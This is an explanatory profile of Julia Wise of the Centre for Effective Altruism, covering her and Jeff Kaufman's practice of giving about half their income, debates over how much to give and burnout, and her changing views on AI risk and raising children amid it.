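# Julia Wise on giving, community norms and living with AI risk

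## Who is Julia Wise, and what is her case for giving?

Julia Wise is an American writer and former social worker who heads the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The team takes reports of problems between people in effective altruism and advises on preventing them. Since 2008 she and her husband, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, have given away a large share of their income, about half in most years, and they publish the figures. She writes about giving, family life and the risks of artificial intelligence.

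Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then act on them. It grew partly out of an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in the 1970s and retells in Singer (2016). He argues that if we would ruin a new pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, we should be willing to spend the same money to save a child far away. In November 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members publicly pledge a set share of their income, usually at least 10%, to effective charities (Yale Daily News). Some people in EA choose a well-paid job in order to donate more, which they call earning to give. Many rely on GiveWell, which estimates charities' cost-effectiveness, or how much good each does with a given amount of money.

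### From social work to CEA

Wise studied sociology at Bryn Mawr College, did low-wage office work at a charity, and then trained as a social worker. She wrote about donating on her first blog, Giving Gladly. An early profile of the couple, The Life You Can Save's *The Joys of Giving Large*, quotes her on her grandmother, who gave away 10% of her income even when living on social security cheques. Lion's Roar's *Julia Wise*, a contributor's note in a Buddhist magazine, mentions the EA meetups she organised in Boston, her seat on GiveWell's board and her job as a communications researcher at CEA.

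By 2017, when Swarthmore profiled its alumnus Kaufman in *More Than Most*, Wise was community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), whom people in EA could approach about difficult situations. She was also president of Giving What We Can from 2017 to 2020, according to CEA's *Meet the team*. She handed over to Luke Freeman in July 2020. Nicole Ross led the Community Health team for part of this period. In her 2026 profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Wise describes herself as head of the team. She probably took over that year, because in a copy of the profile that lists a post from 10 April 2026 she still calls herself a community liaison, though she may just have been slow to update it.

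### Half of an income

The figures below come from the running record that Kaufman publishes as *Donations*.

| Year | Income | Donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% |
| 2011 | $63,500 | $0 | 0% |
| 2013 | $244,000 | $98,950 | 41% |
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 50% |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% |
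| 2024 | $154,400 | $80,100 | 52% |

Income here means adjusted gross income on the US tax return, so 2009 shows less than the $95,000 Wise reports in *Still donating half* (2024). In 2011, when she was at social-work school, the couple gave nothing. From 2014 to 2024 they gave a little over $2 million, about a fifth of it in 2021. The totals exclude matching gifts from employers and the part of Wise's CEA salary that she has turned down.

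In *Giving Half* (2014), Kaufman announced that the couple would donate a flat 50% of their income. They had previously applied different percentages to each salary, some before tax and some after, and he complained that this created strange incentives. He expected that year's income to divide into 50% donations, 23% taxes, 21% savings and 6% spending. He left his Giving What We Can pledge at 30% because he thought programmers' wages would fall at some point. They rose instead, and by 2021 the couple's income had tripled.

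In 2022 Kaufman chose to leave Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a non-profit that tries to detect new pandemics, and household income dropped to about a fifth of its peak. The couple planned to cut their giving to 30% or even 10%. Giving What We Can agreed that a few years below the pledged rate would be consistent with the pledge, since they had exceeded it for so long. Then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA funder, collapsed, and projects that Wise and Kaufman cared about began to close. They kept giving half their income and drew on savings to do it.

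The recipients also changed. Early gifts went to Oxfam, and later ones mostly to charities that GiveWell recommends, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, with some for CEA and funds that support EA projects. In 2024 four fifths of the money went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in US government. Giving rose again in 2025 for reasons related to AI.

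Wise credits habit more than resolve for how long she and Kaufman have kept up their giving. They started in their early twenties, when neither was used to having money, and their spending never caught up with their pay. They buy clothes and furniture secondhand, rarely eat out, cook in rotation with housemates and share a car with one of them. Donating is their default, and each year they give some thought to whether to change the share and more to where the money should go. The pledge and the published figures have made giving part of how they see themselves. Wise thinks that if they were discovering the idea now, in their late thirties, they would probably not be giving half.

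That explanation is plausible, but it comes from a single couple whose income rose ninefold between 2009 and 2021. Giving a third of $86,000 was arguably harder than giving half of $782,000, which left them a great deal to live on, and Wise recalls far more angst per dollar in the early years. She calls it "remarkably good luck" that they could ever afford to give at this rate, and points out that the high-earning years left them with a house and retirement savings. They now keep about $80,000, the median US household income, for a household twice the usual size. Kaufman commented that their net worth was probably falling, but slowly, because the house had gained so much value. A critic in Philanthropy Daily who prefers local giving hoped the couple were saving for retirement. They were, and their 2014 budget put more than three times as much into savings as into spending.

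### What she tells newcomers

In December 2025 Wise wrote *In a discouraging world, you can afford to change things*, an essay for people who had never come across effective giving. She begins with a Christmas play she had just paid $75 to see in Boston, based on Hans Christian Andersen's story of a match girl who freezes to death in the street. When Andersen published it in the 1840s, such deaths were common in European cities. Millions of children still die each year of malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia, but far from Boston or Copenhagen, so theatre-goers there do not see them.

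Her central number is $3,000, the rough cost of preventing one child's death from malaria. The treatment itself costs only a few dollars, but most of the children who get it would have survived anyway, so a donor pays for many treatments to avert one death. If a treatment cost $6 and one in 500 averted a death, for example, each death averted would cost $3,000. Other estimates are higher. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* cites a GiveWell average of $5,500 for mosquito nets. Her argument holds at either price, since a household with an income of $80,000 that gave a tenth could expect to save between one and three lives a year.

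Wise advises readers to decide in advance how much to give and include it in the year's budget, instead of giving on impulse. She suggests 10% as a traditional share. She also separates two kinds of giving that people tend to confuse. Money for the local theatre or a friend's fundraiser, she says, should come from a budget for having "a good life in my community", which she considers a perfectly valid expense, and not from the budget for changing the world.

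Wise asks for much less here than Singer does. She does not say that readers have a duty to give or must keep giving until it hurts, and she does not insist on global health. Readers may prefer systemic change, economic growth, new inventions or the prevention of future disasters, where she and Kaufman did most of their giving that year. This makes the essay easy to accept but somewhat weakens the argument. The $3,000 figure is persuasive because it is concrete, and donors to systemic reform or pandemic prevention have no comparable number. For them, the case rests on the weaker claim that a well-chosen gift probably does a lot of good for a small loss of comfort.

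One commenter, Pedro Freire, proposed hiring people in poor countries to do useful remote work, which would treat them as participants rather than recipients. Wise replied that this mixes two goals and may serve neither well. Remote work requires a computer, reliable internet and usually good English, so the people hired would already be fairly well off by local standards. An organisation short of managers might also do better to pay more for staff who need less supervision.

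### Effectiveness and magnificence

Other critics object to comparing charities by numbers. In December 2024 the New York Times writer Emma Goldberg published "What If Charity Shouldn't Be Optimized?". Introducing an interview with Goldberg, the Dallas public radio station KERA (2025) said that EA has undeniable benefits, but that donors who care only about efficiency can harm small local organisations that don't directly save lives. Goldberg drew on the author Amy Schiller, who wants philanthropy to pay for "magnificence", meaning parks, libraries, places of worship and other things that enrich life. Schiller says philanthropy "has to get out of the business of saving lives", a job she would leave to governments.

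Wise answered in January 2025 with *The ugly sides of two approaches to charity*. She cites an estimate by the journalist Dylan Matthews that the $760 million spent on restoring Notre-Dame cathedral could have prevented 47,500 deaths from malaria. That works out at $16,000 per death prevented, several times the usual estimates, so Matthews was being cautious. Wise then asks who benefits from magnificent projects. More than half of US arts funding goes to the most expensive 2% of projects. New York has 119 billionaires and most African countries have none, so if donors give where they have ties, the money stays where it already is. She also says she cannot imagine telling the parent of a dying toddler that a gift to an art museum affirms the value of humanity.

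But she also criticizes her own side. Michelangelo needed rich patrons, and in a fully equal Florence he would have worked on a farm. World output divided equally would come to about $13,000 a person, which would leave little for museums. She thinks redistribution, pushed to the limit, leads to a world in which everyone has just enough for a life barely worth living. Both camps also neglect pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and the people in EA who work on those may find that their projects never mattered. Her proposals are moderate: donors should look beyond their own region and culture, arts money should go to what more people can enjoy, and anyone who still wants to fund opera may do so, provided nobody ranks it above saving lives.

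Calum Carmichael, of Carleton University in Canada, gave a different reply. Carmichael (2025) observed that Goldberg's own newspaper runs an annual holiday giving guide in which opinion writers recommend charities precisely because they use donations effectively.

One reader of Wise's essay thought it mean-spirited to criticise people who give to cathedrals when nobody complains about those who buy yachts. Another replied that a donor who publicises a gift is implicitly claiming credit for it, and that taxpayers subsidise it. A third objected to the remark about Michelangelo, arguing that if only 1% of people are free to develop their talents, a society loses 99 of every 100 potential geniuses, so equality might produce more great art.

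The hardest objection concerned animals, which Wise had left out, with an apology, to keep things simple. The commenter who raised it put campaigns to free hens from cages at 462 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c* to a person who consumes *c*, so it does 100 times as much for someone living on $365 a year as for someone on $36,500. If that ratio of 100 is a reason not to give to the cathedral, a ratio of 462 should be a reason not to give to the bed nets. The 462 rests on disputed guesses about how much hens suffer, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. Donors who favour people over hens for reasons that can't be expressed as a ratio will find it harder to object when someone else favours Notre-Dame for reasons of that kind.

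### *Strangers Drowning*

Many readers outside EA first read about Wise in *Strangers Drowning* (2015), a book by the New Yorker writer Larissa MacFarquhar about people who go to moral extremes. It also profiles a couple who adopted twenty children and the founder of a leper colony in India. MacFarquhar told New Humanist that she came to the subject through the debate in moral philosophy between Singer's side, which holds that morality may demand almost everything of a person, and Bernard Williams's side, which denies it. She asks whether it is good to live as moral a life as possible, or whether the attempt takes a person too far from ordinary humanity.

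In an extract that The Guardian published as *Extreme altruism* (2015), MacFarquhar presents Wise as someone who believed from childhood that she was not entitled to care more for herself than for anyone else. In the central scene, at an apple orchard soon after college, Wise wanted a candy apple, and Kaufman bought it with his own money, which she thought made it harmless. That night he told her that he was thinking of donating part of his salary too. This meant that the apple had deprived somebody of a bed net, and she found the thought unbearable. The couple decided that Kaufman would give half of his salary and Wise all of hers. Each would also get $38 a week that they had to spend on themselves and could not save or give away, so that a treat would take nothing from anyone else. They had forgotten about taxes, and after a year they cut the giving target to 30%. The chapter also follows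 her reasoning about whether to have children.

MacFarquhar is sympathetic to do-gooders. For them, she writes, "it is always wartime", and in war nobody finds it strange to leave one's family for a cause. Elsewhere she has been harsher about Singer's movement. The Nation's *The Beauty and the Costs of Extreme Altruism* quotes her calling it "the drone program of altruism", because it saves lives from a clean distance.

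Reviewers admired the portraits but disagreed about what they prove. According to The New York Review of Books, stories cannot settle MacFarquhar's question, because her subjects would not accept one another as good. For example, an effective altruist like Wise might well find the adoptive parents impulsive. The review also describes Wise and Kaufman as working out the bare minimum they need and donating the rest, but the couple's accounts contradict this, since a fifth of their 2014 budget was for savings. Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, asked in a review of *Strangers Drowning* whether goodness might lie in the relation between giver and receiver as well as in solving people's problems from afar.

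The Nation's reviewer complained that the book dwells on private consciences and hardly touches the institutions that keep people poor. The same complaint applies to Wise's case for giving, and she and Kaufman had a partial answer. MacFarquhar reports that they knew nothing could really change without governments, but thought that making some lives less stunted was as much as a regular person could hope to do. They have since become slightly more involved in politics, and in 2022 made their first campaign donation since college, to a congressional candidate whose work on pandemic preparedness had impressed Wise.

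Wise's account in *Still donating half* reads like a correction to the book's portrait of her, though she never mentions the book. She writes that in college she worried her commitments would leave no room for a personal life. "Fortunately or unfortunately, it turns out I wasn't that dedicated." She never worked long hours and was not very willing to move to another city for a job, and some of her friends and colleagues have given up much more.

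## How much of a life should go to helping others?

Years before *Strangers Drowning* came out, Wise had faced MacFarquhar's question of whether a person can go too far in trying to be good. The hardest case for her was parenthood, which she wrote about in a short blog post, *Cheerfully* (2013). When she was younger, she realized that her choice to donate or not could decide whether someone else lived or died. She concluded that having a child would be immoral because it would take too much of her time and money away from better causes. When her father said this didn't sound like a life that would make her happy, she told him that her happiness was "not the point".

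A few years later she was bitter. She had always wanted to be a parent, the decision was making her sick and miserable, and the rest of her life looked more like an obligation than a joy. She and Kaufman decided that it "wasn't worth having a breakdown over" and raised their personal spending enough to afford a child. They had none yet when she wrote the post, but the possibility had made her excited about the future again. She suspects everyone has something that would hurt inordinately to give up. She advises testing your limits, making the changes that help others without hurting you too much, and stopping when a sacrifice is making you bitter.

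None of this shows that her first calculation was wrong, since raising a child still uses money that could have bought bed nets. She changed her view of what she could keep up, and she suspects she is more help to the world when content than as a "broken-down altruist". She can't check this, because she can't observe how her life would have gone if she had stuck to the first decision. Under her advice, people who turn bitter easily also have to do less than people who don't. And since her own bitterness took years to build up, someone could follow the advice carefully and still find the limit too late.

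Most readers were grateful for the post. One was fine with giving until it hurts if the hurt is minor, like being hungry after giving a packed lunch to a homeless person, which causes no bitterness. Another, who was uneasy, felt guilty about most of life but drew "a sense of self and empowerment" from the guilt, and thought it might be better to break than to lose it. Wise has little to offer such a person, since her advice is for people who would be glad to be rid of the burden.

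### George Fox's word

The title comes from George Fox, who founded the Quakers. Wise had attended Quaker meetings for ten years. Fox told his followers to "be patterns, be examples" wherever they went, and promised that they would then "come to walk cheerfully over the world, answering that of God in every one". Quakers tend to stress the end of the sentence, which implies that people are equal. Wise's favourite part is "cheerfully", because Fox's enemies had jailed and beaten him and he had every right to be bitter.

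Fox's original letter is sterner than Wise's use of it. It also tells ministers to be "a terror to all the adversaries of God". Wise dates the letter to 1658, but the British Quakers' collection, *Quaker faith & practice* (19.32), gives 1656. Fox dictated it from prison in Cornwall to Ann Downer, who had walked from London to help him. David Swain, writing in *The Australian Friend*, checked how the diarist Samuel Pepys used "cheerful" in the same period. In 1660 Pepys watched a man being hanged, drawn and quartered, and wrote that he looked "as cheerful as any man could do in that condition". Swain concludes that the word meant something closer to courageous and willing than to light-hearted.

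Swain also points out that Fox described walking cheerfully as a result of living as an example. Wise instead uses cheerfulness to test which sacrifices to make. Her reading still holds up better than one might expect, because "willingly" suits her argument at least as well as "cheerfully" does, since she could not willingly give up having children.

Two months after her post, Holden Karnofsky went further in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013), writing that co-founding the organisation had involved "no sacrifice whatsoever". He cited Wise as someone who seemed to find joy in altruism. One commenter, Maxwell Fritz, thought it could sound disingenuous to deny any sacrifice along the way. Wise's history supports Fritz, since she had tried one sacrifice and found that she couldn't bear it.

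### Separate goals, separate budgets

People need a way to divide up their money and time before they become bitter. Wise proposed one in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019). She had noticed that newcomers at EA events get nervous when they talk about their projects or the charities they support, as if someone were about to judge everything they do by its cost-effectiveness. She says the fear is reasonable because some people in EA do think all of life should be judged this way, as she once did.

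Wise has several goals: improving the world, enjoying time with her children, being a good spouse, and feeling connected to her friends and community. She gives each its own time and money. She makes pancakes on Sunday morning and works on Monday morning, and she sees no sense in spending time with her children in a way that contributes to her job. She applies cost-effectiveness strictly, but only to the budget for improving the world. The best cause she can find is usually one she had no personal connection to.

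Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and sets aside 10%, or $6,000, for the most effective charities they can find. A friend then asks for $100 towards the care of a sick uncle. Under Wise's scheme, the $100 comes out of the other $54,000, so giving it might mean two fewer meals out. The $6,000 is untouched, and at her figure of about $3,000 per death prevented, it should save two children. If the $100 came out of the $6,000 instead, the charities would lose a thirtieth of the money needed to save a child. Neither a friend's fundraiser nor a meal out could do as much good with the same $100.

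Kaufman explains in *Keeping Choices Donation Neutral* that the couple have done this since 2009. Dividing the income is "a hard and distressing choice", but they only have to make it once a year. After that, whatever they spend on socks, rent or musical instruments is money they were never going to give away. He admits that the system needed some additions, because a donor could also give something up for others by working longer hours or taking a duller job that pays more, and a budget for money does not settle how much of that to do.

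In December 2021 Wise added a comment listing what she would change. She would no longer describe the people who want to optimise everything as young, because she had come to think they were mostly new to the idea. She would also make it clearer that she wants significant resources to go towards improving the world. She wrote that the essay pushes against a kind of extremism and might push people who give little in the wrong direction. The correction was necessary because someone who spends all $60,000 on themselves and their friends, and is clear about doing so, has followed nearly all the advice in the original essay.

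### Objections from her readers

One of the first commenters, kbog, argued that Wise had confused a method with a moral view, since people can apply cost-effectiveness to their own fitness as easily as to charity. Kbog thought her real question was whether to have any final goal, something wanted for its own sake, other than the good of everyone, and answered no. Kbog argued that if there are moral facts, the best-supported theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, no matter whose. If there are no moral facts, kbog still saw no reason to care more about Wise's friends than about anyone else. Kbog made an exception for whatever is key to a healthy personal life, but did not think this covered local arts organisations.

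The claim that there are no moral facts is not enough to support kbog's conclusion. Even if kbog has no reason to favour Wise's friends, Wise does, because they are her friends. Kbog replied later in the thread that people invented impartial morality because it works better than each person pursuing their own attachments, so any shared norm about how much to sacrifice needs an impartial justification. This is a fair point about what a movement should teach, but Wise's norm might have such a justification if people who follow it keep giving for longer.

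Another commenter, Raemon, agreed that many people support the local arts out of a vague sense of obligation, and thought they should look for a real community and support that instead. Wise replied that her folk dance community was a pretty real one. It has existed in roughly its current form since the 1970s, and its members help each other move house, go to each other's weddings and expect to go to each other's funerals. Most of the real communities she has known span several generations, and she thinks it is hard to start one when almost everyone is in their twenties.

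Kbog also complained that people who are anxious about morality write most of the posts on how to cope with it, and that others then repeat the warnings without having had the problem. "If I think I shouldn't have the mocha," kbog wrote, "I just... don't get the mocha." Wise conceded part of this in a correction nearly three years later. But some readers do have this anxiety. One commenter on *Cheerfully* had felt guilty about booking a holiday or buying a drink at a bar, and still couldn't tell whether buying a new board game was justified.

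Teo Ajantaival doubted that people could keep to the budgets. A goal without limit, like preventing suffering, can always use more resources, and by its standard, doing "well enough" never justifies reserving a share for other goals. In the example above, going from 10% to 11% would free another $600, a fifth of the cost of saving a child's life, and the argument for 11% or 12% is as good as the argument for 10% was. The third restaurant meal in a week is less of a treat than the first, but no ordinary household can give enough to make the next bed net much less valuable. Ajantaival's solution was to count personal goals as self-compassion, which is justified as part of a wider compassion because people have limits. This ends the conflict but gives up Wise's main claim, because friends and hobbies then matter only for what they contribute to the larger goal.

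Wise did not answer Ajantaival, but she did answer Milan Griffes, who asked how large each pot of money should be. She referred Griffes to her post *Tradeoffs* (2012), which Giving What We Can republished the following year. The post starts from opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by spending money on one thing instead of another. Wise used to ask before each purchase what the money could do for a woman in Africa, and whether she valued new jeans more than that woman's groceries for a month. This habit led to the tears over the apple that MacFarquhar later described. She still recommends thinking this way for a while, and compares it to living abroad until you stop converting prices into your own currency. But she writes that she "cannot go the next 70 years counting dead children on every receipt," and she recommends then making a budget that reflects what you found you value,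 with some money for unnecessary things that make you happy.

By 2019 Wise was suggesting giving about 10%, which she told Griffes is significant but still compatible with working for a non-profit. When she wrote *Tradeoffs*, she had thought of donating as basically her only way to make a difference, but she now warned people not to commit to a level of giving that would seriously limit their other options. She sets her own donation budget once a year, and then weighs a holiday, a lunch with a friend and a friend's fundraiser against one another, as other people do. Ajantaival's argument therefore applies only when she sets the budget, though it is just as strong then.

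Tremlett (2024), in *How much should we put in each bucket?*, makes a similar complaint. Wise ends by telling readers to decide how much they "want" to put towards improving the world, but for people who feel morally obliged to do more and more, what they want is the very thing in dispute. Tremlett looked for a principled way to decide how much to put in each bucket, found none, and settled for "an uneasy compromise".

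Kaufman doesn't think there is one either, as the title of *How Much to Give is a Pragmatic Question* (2024) suggests. He feels a strong intellectual pull to give until another dollar would interfere with his work and so reduce the good he does. But he is "not fully altruistic", and he likes some comfort and wants his family to have good lives. He suggests drawing up budgets for giving 5%, 10% and 20% to see what each would be like. He also suggests committing a larger share of future pay rises, because it is much harder to cut back than never to start spending. In his example, a person gives 10% of their current salary plus half of anything above it. Someone who went from $60,000 to $80,000 would then give $16,000, or 20%, and still have $10,000 more to live on before tax.

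If no formula exists, a convention is probably the best substitute. Even kbog nearly agrees with Wise on this, and thought shared standards, such as the 10% pledge or Singer's suggestion of about a third, would ease the problem.

### What is right and what works

In another comment on Wise's essay, MichaelA recommended reading it alongside the distinction in moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. This distinction clears up much of the dispute. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still use an annual budget to decide how much to give, because weighing every coffee against a bed net would be exhausting and might lead to less giving over a lifetime.

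Wise's advice makes sense either as a claim about final goals or as a claim about what works. On the first reading, friends and family matter for their own sake, so a good life has room for them even when the money would do more good elsewhere. On the second, people should spend on friends and family because those who don't will burn out. *Room for Other Things*, an EA Forum essay for people who find EA overwhelming, keeps the two ideas apart. It first explains that people can have several goals without contradiction, and then that having EA as a goal need not mean sacrificing every other commitment.

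The two readings lead to different conclusions in a thought experiment that Tremlett builds on the philosopher Susan Wolf's paper "Moral Saints". Suppose that surgery could remove a person's attachment to friends and family and make them better at helping the world. The person should have the operation if those attachments are only useful, but can refuse if they matter in themselves. A more ordinary case is someone who could give 40% of their income and work just as well, but would live a duller life. The claim about what works implies that this person should give the 40%, while the claim about final goals allows them to keep some of it.

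Wise has written in support of both, though her emphasis has shifted. In *Tradeoffs* she justifies the budget for milkshakes on practical grounds, saying that a generous person who lasts to the age of 100 will help the most people. In 2019 she called her other goals "all fine goals" and did not argue that they help anyone else. In a 2025 post with two colleagues she gave both reasons, putting the intrinsic value of people's wellbeing first. A critic could suspect people of choosing whichever of the two defences excuses them from doing more. Anyone using the advice has to decide which defence they believe, because only the claim about final goals gives them a reason to stop before they have to.

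In *Aim high, even if you fall short*, posted in October 2014, Wise admits that when she hears the question "Is it wrong for me to eat meat?", she immediately translates it as "Do I want to stop eating meat?" and is tempted to answer that animals don't really suffer. She has heard people reason the same way about the distant poor, rejecting a duty to help them because it would require drastic changes. She would rather people were honest about what they think is right and then did part of it. She once spent a summer eating vegan except for ice cream, which was inconsistent but meant that she ate far fewer animal products than usual. People who are open about a standard they don't meet may also persuade someone with more willpower to go further.

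Wise could therefore reply to kbog that she accepts an entirely impartial ethic and falls short of it when she gives to the local arts. But then she could not also call the gift "fine". In the 2014 post she treats the ice cream as a lapse and forgives herself for it, while in the 2019 essay she does not treat the friend's fundraiser as a lapse. She has not said which view applies to most of what people keep for themselves.

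### Burnout, and what the surveys show

Wise's belief that limits make people more useful comes largely from social work. In *Burnout and self-care* (2015) she recalls an evening as an intern at a psychiatric hospital, when she told a young patient that she had to catch her bus. "You get to go home," he said, "but I don't get to go home." She felt awful and asked her supervisor whether she should have stayed longer. The supervisor told her to go home when it was time, because there would always be someone who wanted her to stay, and she couldn't do a good job if she was worn out from the day before.

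Wise compares giving without a budget to going to work with no plan for when to leave, unsure whether to see one more client, or three, or five. Knowing she will stop after eight hours lets her work whole-heartedly until then, and a budget lets her give and spend whole-heartedly too. The supervisor's reason, that tired people do worse work, applies in both cases, though the comparison is imperfect because a hospital has a night shift and nobody takes over when a donor stops. Wise was most worried about the students who asked her after talks whether it was wrong to visit faraway friends, or to buy things for a mother who had scrimped to send them to college. She could think of few surer ways to burn out than distancing yourself from friends and family.

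One reader concluded that, seen this way, the conflict between self and world disappears, because even "a means machine requires oil". That is true only up to a point, because most people want more from their friendships than the minimum that keeps them working.

Wise bases all of this on her own life, her training and her conversations with people in EA. In May 2025, she and two colleagues on the Community Health team, Low and Darnell, turned to survey data in a post called *Positive effects of EA on mental health*. Most respondents to the 2022 EA Survey said their involvement in EA had been neutral or good for their mental health. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found no significant differences by gender, race, level of engagement or preferred cause. Newer members, younger people and students reported slightly larger improvements. Wise and her colleagues suggest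 that choosing priorities can be a relief because it gives people permission not to work on every problem, but that moral philosophy can turn everyday decisions into dilemmas.

Wise and colleagues acknowledge two large gaps: the survey probably under-represents people who left EA after a bad time, and as far as they know, nobody has compared people in EA with similar people outside it. They also note that the answers date from 2022, and that fear of existential risk or stress over the FTX collapse may have changed things since.

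One commenter, hbesceli, had guessed that EA was roughly neutral for mental health and expected a strong selection effect, so the survey hardly changed their mind. Wise agreed that neutral was a good starting point, but said the evidence did not support people who start by assuming EA is harmful. Another commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, argued that people overrate the benefits of whatever they choose to do, and expected that most smokers would call smoking neutral or good for their mental health. Catherine Low, a co-author, conceded that the true picture could well be more negative, but still found the results encouraging because she had expected worse from the stories people brought to her at work. She also reasoned that if many people were leaving after a few hard years, the long-standing members who remained should be the most positive, but they were slightly less positive than newer members.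 This is a sensible check, though new members' enthusiasm could hide the same pattern.

Seven months earlier, VictorW (2024) had argued the opposite in *EA is bad for mental health (and I'm tired of pretending it's not)*. VictorW argues that EA's ideas and environment put its members at risk, and that some of the conflict between its philosophy and good mental health can't be fixed. The survey can't rule this out. It casts doubt on the claim that EA harms most of the people who stay in it, but it doesn't show whether people become healthier or more generous by keeping a budget or by stopping when they feel bitter.

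In September 2025 Wise again wrote from experience, in *You're not alone when life events affect work*. Her role as a contact person at EA conferences is to deal with problems at the event, but people often come to her about other things, such as a lost pregnancy, a failed marriage or a relative's suicide. Sometimes two people in a row have each told her that they must be the only one there dealing with such a thing. Her sample is skewed, because people who seek out a contact person are more likely than most to be in trouble, but she claims only that any sizeable group will include a few people in trouble. The post's two commenters agreed, from their own experience.

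Wise advises giving an employer a vague explanation, such as "a family situation", but being specific about what will change, such as fewer hours, time off or less travel. Shorter hours may mean lower pay. People asking for a raise usually do best to cite the value of their work rather than their personal needs, but Wise thinks this may be different for someone who took a low salary for ethical reasons and whose circumstances have since changed.

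## How does she live with the belief that AI may change everything?

In the summer of 2011 Wise read a lot of LessWrong, a forum where people were already arguing that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. She could see how a badly aimed AI "might be the end of everything", but she paid the risk little attention for the next six years. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022) she tries to work out why, and what changed her mind.

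She was already dedicated to global health and didn't want anything competing with it. Funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) seemed to be the one concrete thing a donor could do about AI, and she didn't understand what its staff were doing or how it would help. The people who worried about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture. She only recognised these reasons later. At the time, she consciously thought that the world had so much suffering in it that its end might not be so bad.

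She has since noticed that this thought is stronger when she is depressed, and she doesn't know which mood gives the truer picture. One reader had noticed the same thing and trusted bad moods more, because in good ones it took effort to remember how badly off many people and animals are. Wise shared the worry but said she had been sloppy in 2011. She said the world could well get better, and an AI with the wrong goals could make the world worse without ending it.

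In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's, who had worked at an early version of MIRI, talked to some old friends and became very worried that powerful AI might come soon. She was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, and to Wise "she felt like My People". Wise began to feel viscerally that superhuman AI could be very bad for everything she cared about. Having children had also given her a gut feeling that it was extremely important for them to live long lives. She looked again at what could be done and found newer projects, such as work on AI policy, that she could follow. Her donations hardly changed at first, because most of the obvious work already had funding, but she started encouraging other people to consider working on global catastrophic risks.

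Wise concludes that you can't tell much about whether people are right from the subculture they belong to. People on LessWrong were also keen on cryonics (freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them), which she thinks deserves much less attention than AI safety. Her own annoyance at "AI people" was a warning sign that she missed.

A commenter who had grown more sceptical of AI risk drew the opposite lesson from her story. He or she said an old friend Wise had more in common with had made her feel that she should care, and that she hadn't studied the arguments or found experts to defer to. "Yep, that's all true," Wise replied. She said people do choose which arguments to dig into "based on arbitrary factors and tribalism", and that she would have liked a better way to decide.

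I'd put the commenter's point more strongly than Wise does in her reply.

Wise had accepted in 2011 that AI might end everything. In 2017, by her account, she reconsidered the remedies rather than the evidence for the danger. A well-informed friend's alarm is some evidence, but this friend had worked at MIRI, so she was closer to the people Wise had discounted than her background suggests. Watching for annoyance also helps a person catch only the ideas they wrongly dismiss, because they won't feel annoyed when they adopt a bad idea from a likeable friend.

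### A blacksmith's child in 1750

In February 2024 Wise published *Raising children on the eve of AI* on her blog Otherwise. She was used to thinking about AI as "doom / not doom", but the historian Ian Morris and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel had prompted her to ask what kind of transformation might come. She lists four possibilities: AI kills or incapacitates a lot of people; war, disease and general chaos increase; everyone lives in plenty, possibly as minds running on computers; or something happens that she hasn't imagined. She finds all of these hard to picture, and mostly imagines her children going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones".

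Even if AI changes things only as fast as the industrial revolution did, she feels that parents today are like parents in 1750 training their children to be good blacksmiths and shoemakers when factories were coming. The families around her still expect school to lead to college, a career and a nice life. But she also thinks a parent in 1750 who refused to teach a child shoemaking would have been wrong, because factories took a long time to replace the old trades. Many groups in history have believed the world was about to end, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal life.

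So the analogy supports opposite advice depending on the date, and Wise admits she may have the timing wrong. In 2024 she thought the path from school to career was really likely to change a lot at some point in her children's lifetimes. In *Why we're still doing normal school* (June 2025) she thought AI was very likely to change work, the economy and daily life considerably before they grew up.

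The 2024 essay also reached readers outside EA. In the New York magazine feature *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (2025), Benjamin Wallace opens with the essay and credits it with putting a new kind of parenting anxiety into words. The feature is about people preparing their children for what is coming, whether they fear AI or welcome it.

### Is it fair to the children?

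When Wise was younger, she thought it would be immoral to have a child because the money could help other people. Here she asks whether it is fair to the child. A friend's parents, who feared nuclear war in the 1980s, asked their priest the same question, and "fortunately for my friend, the priest said yes". One reader of the LessWrong version called this sleight of hand, arguing that if priests had said no, couples might have waited and had a baby boom in the 1990s, and those children would presumably have been the fortunate ones.

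Wise thinks it is clearly better to have a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to be born. Most children seem to her to have a pretty good time from about age one, so she thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would still be very worthwhile. When asked, her older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

If every year of a life is good, this argument works whatever the odds of catastrophe, because even a very short life is good overall. That is a strength, since nobody knows the odds. But Wise assumes that the worst case is death and not "some kind of dystopia or torture scenario", and she admits that she hasn't thought the alternative through. Suppose a child is sure of ten good years, then has a 2% chance of fifty terrible ones, each ten times as bad as a good year is good. The expected harm (2% of 500) cancels the ten good years. Small probabilities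 then matter a great deal, and Wise doesn't estimate them. She tells undecided readers to think about it more than she has.

She also cites a U-shaped curve of happiness over life, with children at one of the high ends. A reader linked to an article disputing the curve and said that other analyses show happiness simply falling with age. This weakens her point less than it seems to, because children would be at the top of that curve too. The bigger problem, which she mentions herself, is that there isn't good data on children's happiness, perhaps because it is hard to know what their answers mean.

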